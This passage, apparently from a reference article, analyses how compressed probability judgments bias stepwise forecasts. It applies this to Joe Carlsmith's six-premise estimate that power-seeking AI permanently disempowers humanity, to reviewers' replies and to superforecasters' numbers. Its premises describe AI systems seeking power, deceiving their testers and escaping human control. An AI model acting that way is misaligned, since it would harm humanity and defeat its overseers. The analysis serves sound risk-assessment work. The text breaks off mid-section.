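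The stepwise estimate is lower than the direct one in all three conjunctions. The direct estimate is closer to the truth for the conjunction of six likely steps, and the stepwise estimate is closer for the other two. Real direct estimates may be higher than those in the table, since people often seem to average the steps' probabilities.

### Why unlikely steps matter more

One doubtful step outweighed five likely ones because compression has a limited effect on likely steps but not on unlikely ones. Let p be a step's true probability and q its judged probability, and suppose the middle is 50%. Compression moves q from p toward 50% but never past it.

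If p is above 50%, then q lies between 50% and p. The ratio q/p tells us how much the error changes the product, and

q/p ≥ 0.5/p ≥ 0.5

because p can't exceed 1. Even a judge who answers 50% to everything can at most halve the contribution of a likely step. Nate Silver's forecast for Donald Trump, with 50% for all six stages, is the extreme case. If every stage had really been certain, the product would have been too low by a factor of 2 to the power of 6, or 64.

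If p is below 50%, then q lies between p and 50%, so q/p can be as high as 0.5/p. This grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a small p and a compression factor c, q is roughly p to the power of c, and so

q/p ≈ 1 / p^(1 − c)

With a factor of 0.6, a 1% step comes out 6 times too high, a 0.1% step 16 times too high and a one-in-a-million step about 250 times too high. Likely steps change much less, proportionally. No step above 50% loses more than about 13% of its value, and the loss is largest near 84%. It takes ten steps at 95% to cancel the overestimate from one step at 5%.

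The least likely steps therefore mainly determine whether compression makes a product too low or too high. Compression across a long list of probable steps makes the product too low, as Yudkowsky warned, but one step whose true probability is very low can reverse the error.

The asymmetry depends on where the middle is. For a middle of m, the rule becomes

judged log odds = c × true log odds + (1 − c) × log odds of m

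If a judge sees ten listed options and takes 10% as the middle, a factor of 0.6 turns a 95% step into 71%, and six such steps give 12.6%. The estimate for a likely step can now fall by up to nine-tenths. A 30% step is now above the middle, so it falls to 20% instead of rising to 38%.

Compressing all probabilities by a single factor is also a simplification. Enke and Graeber's participants were more certain about problems whose correct answers were near 0 or 100%, so people may compress an obviously safe step less than a merely likely one. Random misreading implies the opposite. With an error rate of 10%, Costello and Watts's formula turns a route's 0.1% probability into an estimate of about 10%, and the ten routes together come to about 65% instead of 14.6%. Results for tiny probabilities depend heavily on which description is right and on whether people answer in percentages or odds. This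 matters in surveys about extinction from AI.

### Undoing the compression

If a judge compresses by a known factor, dividing her log odds by that factor recovers the true probability. This is a form of recalibration, which adjusts probabilities to match outcomes better. Suppose the homeowner compressed her estimates for the three steps by a factor of 0.6. Recalibration raises them from 80%, 70% and 75% to 91%, 80% and 86%, and their product from 42% to 63%. The product is now close to her direct estimate of 60%, but only because of the factor chosen for this example. If she also compressed her direct estimate by 0.6, recalibration raises it to 66%.

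Alur and colleagues recalibrated their system's forecasts with a standard method called Platt scaling. In its simplest form it multiplies the log odds by a coefficient a, which is the same as replacing a forecast p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

They used √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. It undoes a compression factor of about 0.58 and turns a forecast of 80% into 92%. On a set of real forecasting questions, it improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead.

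The superforecasters' forecasts would have scored best with a coefficient of 1.72. This is evidence of compression that random error alone can't explain. The coefficient comes from comparing outcomes with the stated forecasts, so it would have been below 1 if random error had been the main problem.

A typical superforecaster may not compress by 0.58, because Alur and colleagues used the median forecast for each question, and pooling also produces middling numbers. If ten people each have different evidence that an event is likely, their combined evidence should support a higher probability than any one of them would give, but their median forecast is no higher than a typical member's.

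Most of the improvement in the system's score came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. Near 0% or 100%, a correction barely changes the score. Raising a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% for an event that happens improves the score by only 0.000024. A good overall score is therefore little evidence that √3 is the right coefficient for very small or very large probabilities, where the choice of coefficient has the most effect on a product.

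The best coefficient can also vary with the questions. The best coefficient for the system itself was 2.27, well above √3, but Alur and colleagues did not adopt it because they worried about overfitting to one set of questions. When they instead fitted Platt scaling to an older set of questions, the Brier score improved only to 0.1104.

Recalibration overcorrects when the original estimates aren't compressed. Suppose a judge correctly gives each of six steps 80%, for a product of 26%. Recalibrating with a coefficient of √3 raises each step to 92% and the product to 59%. If she had correctly given each step 20%, the recalibrated product would be about 190 times too low. For the forecaster who confused two kinds of event, a reader should pull the estimates toward the middle, because only 74% of the events she puts at 90% happen. This holds even though her average answer to a 90% event is 74%,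 which seems to call for pushing her estimates away from the middle.

Correction also pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth, as Alur and colleagues point out. This is a particular danger when correcting the product of several steps instead of the steps themselves. The first chain in the table has a true probability of 73.5%, but compression of its steps puts the product at 38.8%. Dividing the log odds of each step by 0.6 before multiplying restores the right answer, while doing the same to the product lowers it to 32%.

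Assuming the wrong middle causes a similar mistake. If a judge is considering ten options, her estimate for a step may be pulled toward 10%, so that 30% becomes 20%. A correction that assumes a middle of 50% then lowers it further, to 9%. Some hedging is also justified. A judge may have left a few percentage points for a route to failure that nobody has thought of, and stretching her estimate toward 100% removes them.

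Forecasters who answer hundreds of questions with known outcomes can find their own coefficient and check it on new questions. The steps in Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe have no such record, so anyone who corrects his probabilities for those steps, or the superforecasters' probabilities, has to assume a coefficient.

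## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while working on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely people were to permanently lose control of the world, by 2070, to AI systems they had built. He divided the estimate into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

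| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
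| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left his six numbers from 2021 unchanged. AI agents have improved greatly since then, and a reader in late 2026 would probably give the first two premises much higher probabilities. Setting both to 100% raises the product to 9.9%. The other four numbers may also be out of date, because Carlsmith chose them for systems that might arrive at any time in the next half-century, and people have less time to make the systems safe if they arrive early.

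The two premises at 40% lower the product most, and doubling both would raise it to 21%. One is about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what its designers intend. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he found it much harder to judge how difficult that would be. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless the systems were deceiving their testers.

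The other 40% is the probability that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the loss of all human power. That much damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but far short of the end of human control, and Carlsmith thought the world might still respond in time.

### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Low but plausible values for the premises gave a product of about 1%, and high ones gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

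Carlsmith also acknowledged, citing Yudkowsky's essay and Kaufman's reply, that his method could have the three faults Yudkowsky had described: updating too little on the earlier premises, avoiding very high probabilities, and missing other routes to the conclusion.

Carlsmith accepted that some routes to catastrophe bypass a premise, and called his figure a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He later told a critic that he doubted they made up as much as half of the risk. Even if they did, the total would be only about 10%.

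Carlsmith defended splitting the question by arguing that not splitting it has problems too. A person who forecasts catastrophe directly, or from very few premises, can overlook how many separate things must be true for it to happen. Finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. The experiments on spinners and on physicians' predictions support him, at least when the alternative is judging the whole sequence with its steps in view.

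In an appendix, Carlsmith tried some other versions of the argument. The shortest has three premises: the systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and deployed systems disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%. He then reversed the claims, so that each premise described a way for things to go well. The systems may never become possible (35%). If they do, safe ones may not be much harder to build (65%). If they are, the dangerous ones may still not disempower humanity (80%). By the sum rule, the chance of avoiding this catastrophe is

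0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 95%

These versions agree because Carlsmith tried to keep his probabilities consistent across them. He also said that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A test of whether the number of premises affects the estimate would give each version to different people, as Tversky and Koehler did with causes of death. Carlsmith's report also has no direct estimate from before he listed the premises, so it is unclear whether naming the points at which catastrophe could fail to happen made him think it less likely.

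### Soares: too many steps, on the wrong side

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was one of several people who reviewed the argument for Open Philanthropy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises of the short version. Their product is 77%, which he thought was a little too low.

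Soares suspected that Carlsmith's answer came mostly from the number of steps. If a judge tries to look reasonably uncertain and gives each of n steps about 50%, the product is 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. This fits Soares's suspicion, but many other sets of numbers also give 5%. Carlsmith's average step (the geometric mean) was 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one. Someone who gave every step a middling number without thinking would have had similar averages in both.

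Like Yudkowsky, Soares thought that judges update too little on the earlier steps. He argued that if the first few stages of a forecast come true, some underlying force is probably behind them and will probably drive the remaining stages too.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each of six steps toward disaster has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 30% chance in a careful one. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless, so the correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Their product is 27%, whereas a judge who assigns 60% to every step gets 4.7%.

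To fix this mistake, the judge has to notice what the careless world's steps have in common. Correcting for compression would not be enough, because with a compression factor of 0.6, each 60% becomes 66% and the product rises only to 8.5%.

Carlsmith agreed with the general point and suggested some common causes, such as very rapid AI progress or widespread incompetence in society's response. He saw less connection between other steps. For example, the timing of the systems' arrival seems to have little to do with how hard alignment is. His probabilities don't rise from step to step, but they wouldn't have to if the later steps were less likely on their own.

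Soares also tried the six-step version, choosing numbers quickly and rounding them to the nearest 5%. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, for a product of 69%. He had predicted that the product would be below his 77%, and took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the problem. This was one person's informal test, and he knew what he was looking for. Unlike Carlsmith's appendix, though, it didn't start from numbers that had to match. The extra steps lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, far less than the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

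The reversed version did not reassure Soares at all. In Carlsmith's framing, any one of several things going right is enough for survival, so giving each a 50% chance puts survival at 63 in 64 with six steps, or 7 in 8 with three. Soares wanted a version in which several things must all go right. For illustration, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%), which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

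Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether survival really needs all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or researchers might solve an easy problem despite an indifferent research culture. If humanity had a 30% chance of survival whenever at least one of the three was missing, its overall chance would rise from 22.5% to about 46% (22.5% + 0.775 × 30%).

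Carlsmith's broader reply was that some arguments need more things to be true than others. He gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. Nobody should object to splitting that prediction into steps. It takes skill to choose steps that match the real uncertainties, and to make any factor that drives several steps a step of its own. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts, that AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and that three was close to the minimum.

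Much of their disagreement was about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, rather than about method. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning of that size. He also thought the world would waste any warning it did get, citing COVID-19, which cost about ten trillion dollars and had not, in his view, led governments to control dangerous virus research. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy a great deal. He expected bans and intense international cooperation if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. But he had some sympathy with the idea that damage on that scale would usually lead to complete disempowerment, and was considering a higher number for that step. Raising it from 40% to 90%, with no other change, would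 take the product from 5.1% to 11.6%.

### Lifland: asking how humanity reaches safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises describe how a catastrophe would happen, when it may be more useful to ask how the world would become safe. He compared this to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions that almost guarantee a win instead of just avoiding the next loss. For AI, a winning position might be one in which the major developers have agreed to slow down and can reliably stop anyone else from deploying a dangerous system.

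Lifland thought that Carlsmith's framing leads people to neglect the number of developers. Readers considering whether a dangerous system will seize power tend to imagine one system and one company. But if there are twenty developers, each with an independent 95% chance of never deploying a dangerous system, the chance that none of them ever does is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. Disaster at this step is then 64% likely. Lifland thought that very high probabilities of failure can be reasonable here, but that people find them hard to reach by reasoning about steps and feel overconfident when they write them down.

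Carlsmith agreed that the world needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report might have emphasised this more. He resisted making a good future the target, because that would require covering every other way the future could go badly, including human misuse of well-aligned AI. Lifland accepted that this would widen the project, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

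His own probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He estimated a 35% to 40% probability of existential catastrophe from AI by any route. So routes that bypass the premises added at most ten percentage points, and most of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's came from the probabilities they gave the premises.

### Correcting the estimates for compression

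Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six premises: Lifland, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, the researchers Neel Nanda, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, and an anonymous software engineer. The corrected products below are this reference's own calculations, made by undoing the illustrative compression factor of 0.6 in each step before multiplying.

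| Judge | Six steps, in order (%) | Product | Corrected product | Stated overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 44% | 72% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9.0% | 15% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5.1% | 5.6% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
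| Anonymous engineer | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.000000002% | 0.00002% |

The correction raises Carlsmith's estimate by only half a percentage point. It raises his 65% steps to 74%, his 80% step to 91% and his 95% step to 99%, which together would increase the product by 53%. But it also lowers his two 40% steps to 34%, which reduces the product by 29%.

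A step at 50% has log odds of zero, so dividing by any factor doesn't change it, and steps near 50% move only a little. Small changes can still add up when they all go the same way. If Carlsmith had given 60% instead of 40% to the two steps he thought least likely, the correction would have raised the product from 12% to 22%. His actual result is stable because some of his steps are above 50% and others below. It also changes little with other compression factors, since a milder factor of 0.8 gives 5.5% and a severe one of 0.4 gives 4.7%.

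So reluctance to use extreme numbers does not by itself explain why Carlsmith's estimate is so much lower than Kokotajlo's. Before correction, Kokotajlo's product is 8.5 times as high. His higher numbers for alignment and disempowerment, the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%, account for a factor of 4.5. A correction always moves a step further from 50% on the same side, so Carlsmith could not get from 40% to Kokotajlo's 75% and 95% without changing his view of those two questions.

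Kokotajlo's case seems to fit the compression theory better. All his steps are above 50%, so the correction raises each one, and their product goes from 44% to 72%. His stated overall estimate was 65%, well above the uncorrected product. A compression factor of 0.68 would make the corrected product match that estimate.

The gap shows that Kokotajlo did not simply multiply his probabilities for the steps, but there are other possible explanations for it. He may have been counting routes that bypass a premise. If they made up a third of the total risk, a share that would not have surprised Carlsmith, they would account for nearly all of the difference. Kokotajlo also argued for giving some weight to the views of more pessimistic people, which could have raised his overall figure without changing his steps. His 65% may itself be compressed, in which case the same correction would raise it to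 74%.

Most of the other reviewers' overall estimates are close to the product of their step probabilities, and Lifland's is that product. These overall figures therefore can't serve as separate direct estimates to check the steps against.

The correction moves people's estimates further apart. It nearly doubles Lifland's and Levinstein's, but divides Garfinkel's by five and Thorstad's by about ten thousand. Thorstad's numbers also make it hard to believe that one correction factor fits everyone. He gave the alignment premise 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, so he was willing to use extreme probabilities. But applying the formula means assuming he really believed something like 0.001% and 0.01%.

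The result also depends on which version of the argument the judge answers, even if every version reflects the same beliefs. The correction reduces the product of Carlsmith's three-premise version from 4.6% to 1.7%, because two of its three steps are below 50%. If he had given 5.1% as a direct estimate, the correction would have reduced it to 0.8%. Undoing compression therefore requires knowing which numbers the judge estimated directly and which he calculated from them. For Carlsmith, the six premises are the natural choice, since he wrote that he had grown used to thinking in those terms.

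### Later chains

Applied to a recent estimate, the same calculation goes against the usual complaint about stepwise reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Unlike Carlsmith's estimate, this one has no deadline and covers only that outcome.

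| Stage | In the post | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent agents | 90% | 97% |
| Ordinary training fails to make them safe | 30% | 20% |
| Better methods also fail | 30% | 20% |
| Near-disasters fail to bring about a shutdown | 40% | 34% |
| The systems are able to defeat humanity | 80% | 91% |
| Product | 2.6% | 1.1% |

The correction cuts the estimate by more than half. Three of the five stages are below 50%, so if the blogger was reluctant to use extreme numbers, that reluctance made catastrophe look more likely. This is the opposite of the effect Harms feared, though he was right that middling numbers can distort a chain like this one.

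His other objections do suggest that 2.6% is too low. He noticed that the blogger trusted better alignment methods partly because developers could train the AI's drives through reinforcement learning, rewarding the behaviour they want. But that stage assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so the blogger seems to have counted the same evidence twice. If someone who took the earlier failure as given would put the better methods' chance of failing at 60% instead of 30%, the product would double to 5.2%.

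Harms also asked why the two alignment stages were separate. Merging them gives alignment a 91% chance of success and a 9% chance of failure. The product stays the same, but 91% is a much bolder claim than two separate estimates of 70%, and a cautious judge asked only the merged question might not go that high. If she believed the chance of failure was 9% but compressed it by 0.6, she would put failure at 20%, and the estimate for the whole chain would be 5.8%. Splitting the question can therefore make it easier to express a confident belief through two moderate estimates.

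Routes outside the chain matter even more in this case. The blogger gave roughly another 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through human misuse. That is about three times the 2.6% product of the five stages. Quoting 2.6% as the blogger's estimate of AI catastrophe in general therefore leaves out most of the probability the blogger gave it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 study of how safeguards might fail, describes a sequence of failures but assigns them no probabilities and does not estimate the chance of extinction. In the sequence, alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery all fail. This is only an illustration, since some dangers skip a stage. For instance, a person can misuse an obedient AI system even if alignment has not failed.

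Long chains can also give high estimates if the probability of each step is high. A 2026 forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, considers eleven claims that would each rule out disaster if true, such as that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence or that intelligence brings moral goodness. The blogger's probabilities that the claims are false multiply to 42%, an average of about 92% per step.

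The headline figure is lower because the blogger then combined the product, with a weight of 40%, with the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, with a weight of 60%. The blogger called the 60% weight largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight used for the superforecasters a year earlier, the same eleven steps would have given 9%.

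## Superforecasters on the same six steps

The first reviewers of Carlsmith's report were mostly philosophers and researchers. In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment put his six premises to 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it listed as AI experts. A charitable fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started the project, and Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took it over when FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract, which also covered forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

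Good Judgment grew out of a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the team's pooled forecasts beat a plain average of ordinary forecasters by more than 60%. Most of the tournament's questions were about near-term world events, so the team's record is a weaker guide to forecasts about 2070.

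The 21 superforecasters first worked alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a shared platform, where the group could challenge each other and change their numbers, and other superforecasters added their judgments. Everyone had a last chance to revise in May 2023, and Good Judgment then took the median of their latest answers.

The survey also had a question that the earlier reviewers had not answered. After reading that multiplying many premises might bias an estimate downward, respondents were asked whether the product of their probabilities differed "significantly" from the probability they would have given if they had judged the catastrophe directly, and in which direction.

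This question is a poor test of the bias, because anyone answering it has already worked through the steps and has just read a reason to think the product is too low. Seventeen of the 21 superforecasters let Good Judgment publish their reviews, but the public table of results contains only probabilities, not answers to this question. The table includes each person's overall probability of catastrophe, which we can compare with the product of their probabilities for the six steps.

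### Agreement up to a trillion dollars of damage

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, median | Superforecasters in May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
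| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters considered each of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith had, but the fourth less likely. Multiplying the four probabilities therefore gives similar chances that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, 13.5% from Carlsmith's estimates and 10.4% from the superforecasters' medians.

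Nearly all of the disagreement is about the last two steps, where Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 38% and the superforecasters' to 2%. Soares had argued that an AI system able to do that much damage could probably take over completely. The superforecasters' 5% for a complete takeover suggests that they expected people to regain control almost every time.

The last premise concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to take power from humanity permanently, which Carlsmith considers mostly an ethical question. A record of accurate forecasts is little help in answering it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises their product from 0.21% to 0.5%, so most of the gap between their product and his remains.

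He lowered his estimate only slightly in response to the project. The written reviews had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. Still, he reasoned that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower ones had to reduce it at least a little. He also suspected that good forecasters' main advantage might be in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to convey in a written argument.

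Some AI forecasters object that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmark tests. That record is most relevant to the first premise, which the superforecasters already rated as more probable than Carlsmith did. Raising their probabilities for the first two premises to 100% increases the product of all six to only 0.29%.

### Why medians don't multiply

The median overall estimate in May 2023 was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the six steps. This gap could appear even if every forecaster had multiplied correctly, so it doesn't necessarily measure the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people judge the catastrophe more likely when they consider it as a whole than when they break it into steps.

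Suppose three forecasters judge an event with two steps:

| Forecaster | First step | Second step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Cara | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 18% |

Each person's overall estimate is exactly the product of their estimates for the steps. Yet the median estimates for the steps multiply to 9%, half the median overall estimate. Ann and Ben disagree about which step is the obstacle, so Cara's estimate is the median for both steps, even though her overall estimate is the lowest.

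If Cara instead gives each step 80%, her overall estimate is 64%. The median for each step is now 80%, so the product of the medians is also 64%, but the median overall estimate is still 18%. The product of the medians can therefore be far too low or far too high to represent the group's overall estimate.

When the superforecasters worked alone, the product of their medians for the six steps was 0.89%, about three times their median overall estimate of 0.3%. Eight months later, the product was about a fifth of the median overall estimate. If the gap measured a bias from multiplying, that bias would have had to change direction.

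The individual answers help explain the first gap. Many of the superforecasters thought one step was very unlikely, but the step differed from person to person. AI Expert 8 gave 0.001% to a trillion dollars of damage, AI Expert 1 gave 0.1% to humanity losing power, and Non-expert 2 gave 5% to the systems becoming possible by 2070. Each of these answers made that forecaster's product of the step probabilities tiny, but had little effect on the median for the step.

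The public table has individual answers only from the first round. By May 2023 other superforecasters had joined and the group had discussed the questions, so it isn't clear which answers produced the gap in the other direction.

### Each forecaster's own product

Eighteen of the 21 gave a single number for their overall probability. For thirteen of them, that number is the product of their six step probabilities or very close to it, allowing for rounding. For example, AI Expert 3's steps multiply to 7.8%, and the stated figure is 7.7%. AI Expert 1's multiply to 0.00001%, and the stated figure is 0.000009%, which the expert is unlikely to have reached without multiplying.

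The other five are:

| Forecaster | Six steps, in order (%) | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI Expert 10 | 91.5, 89, 49, 0.054, 29, 78 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% |

AI Expert 10 answered every question twice, under two definitions of one of Carlsmith's terms, and Carlsmith averaged the answers. A product of averages can differ from an average of products, so this row is not a fair check.

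AI Experts 4 and 9 may have misread the conditional questions. Each gave the same probability overall as for the fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power. That would make sense if they estimated the chance of this happening at all, instead of its chance once AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. If so, AI Expert 4 thought there was a 7% chance of such damage and a 5% chance of losing power, which is consistent.

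The reading doesn't fit perfectly. AI Expert 4 gave the sixth premise 6%, and a catastrophe that consists of losing power can't be more likely than losing power. But Non-expert 10 also seems to have been undecided between two readings, giving the overall probability as "20% or around 0%". That person answered 20% for the sixth premise, and their six answers multiply to 0.0002%.

This kind of misreading would make the recorded steps too low. If AI Expert 4 meant a 7% chance of the damage and a 5% chance of losing power, the probability of losing power given the damage is 5/7, or 71%, instead of the 5% in the table. The same calculation for AI Expert 9 gives 15/40, or 38%, instead of 15%. Changing only those two entries raises the first-round median for the fifth premise from 13.5% to 20%.

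The two experts could also have judged the catastrophe as a whole and ignored the product. People tend to overestimate conjunctions when they judge them directly, and Fischhoff's participants overestimated the probability of his least likely set of spinners about fortyfold. Direct judgment could therefore explain AI Expert 9's overall figure, which is about 37 times the product. AI Expert 4's is about 700 times the product, far beyond anything in those experiments. Routes that bypass Carlsmith's premises could also raise an overall figure, but they would have to account for nearly all of the risk the two experts saw.

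Non-expert 1 is more likely to show the bias that the survey asked about, with an overall estimate a little under twice the product of the step estimates. Non-expert 6's overall estimate of 12% was below the product. That person's two answers of 100% may have been rounded up, since replacing both with 87% would lower the product to 12%.

For the eighteen people who gave a single overall number, the median of their products is 0.20% and the median of their stated figures is 0.25%. Comparing each person's product with their own stated figure removes the problem with medians and leaves very little of the gap. But most of these people evidently multiplied to get their overall figure, so they never gave the separate direct estimate needed to test whether stepwise and direct estimates agree.

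That affects how to read the 0.2% and the 1% from May 2023. If the 1% is a direct judgment of the whole, someone who distrusts multiplication may prefer it as a correction to the steps, while someone who distrusts direct estimates may prefer the 0.2%. But if most people were still multiplying in May, both figures come from stepwise estimates and differ only in whether the median was taken after multiplying (the 1%) or before (the 0.2%). The 1% is then the better summary of the group's view, because half of the group gave that much or more. The 0.2% combines the middle answers of what may be six different people, and perhaps none of them believed it.

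The estimates behind the 1% varied widely. In the first round they ranged from zero to 15%, with a mean of 2.6%, about ten times the median.

### The question about 2200

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and estimate the chance that, by 2200, losing control of it will have caused human extinction or drastically curtailed humanity's future. The median answer was 6%. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's premises.

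The questions differ in several ways besides whether people had to list the steps, so this doesn't by itself show that people see more danger without listing them. The 6% covers the years up to 2200, and an AI system built in 2065 can do much more in 135 years than in five. It also covers any loss of control, including one with no earlier trillion-dollar disaster or one that begins with a system built out of curiosity.

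A rough calculation shows how much the later deadline could matter. Dividing the superforecasters' overall 1% by their 80% for the first premise gives a 1.25% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if the systems become possible. If they become possible in 2055 and the yearly risk then stays constant, 1.25% over the 15 years to 2070 grows to about 11% over the 145 years to 2200, more than the 6% they gave. Starting from the product of medians instead gives 0.26% by 2070 and 2.5% by 2200. The risk may well fall as people learn to control the systems, so the calculation shows only that the deadline could account for the whole difference.

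The two questions also concern different technology. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's systems would be possible by 2070 and a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then. Carlsmith notes that these answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the definitions justify such a large gap. A forecaster who thinks AGI is more powerful than Carlsmith's systems may also think it is more dangerous.

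The 40% chance of AGI by 2070 is also out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares repeated surveys, in which the most common view of AI among superforecasters moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A higher chance of AGI by 2070 would raise the 2.4% but wouldn't by itself change the 6%, which already assumes AGI has arrived.

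Forecasts from a different group show how strongly people's answers can depend on the deadline and the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a panel of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.12%. They gave a median of 30% to AI seriously harming humanity within a thousand years, where serious harm included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The institute chose the panel for its scepticism, so these figures don't represent superforecasters in general.

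Good forecasters can also disagree widely when there are no steps to multiply. Samotsvety Forecasting, whose members have strong records in public forecasting competitions, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. Eleven members gave a pooled estimate of 38%, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, but five members without close ties before they joined still gave 23%. Good Judgment's 6% answers a similar question, with the added deadline of 2200. Neither question is split into steps, so most of the difference between 6% and 38% probably comes from what the two groups believe about AI.

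### Correcting the superforecasters for compression

Undoing a compression factor of 0.6 barely changed Carlsmith's estimate, but it changes the superforecasters' a great deal:

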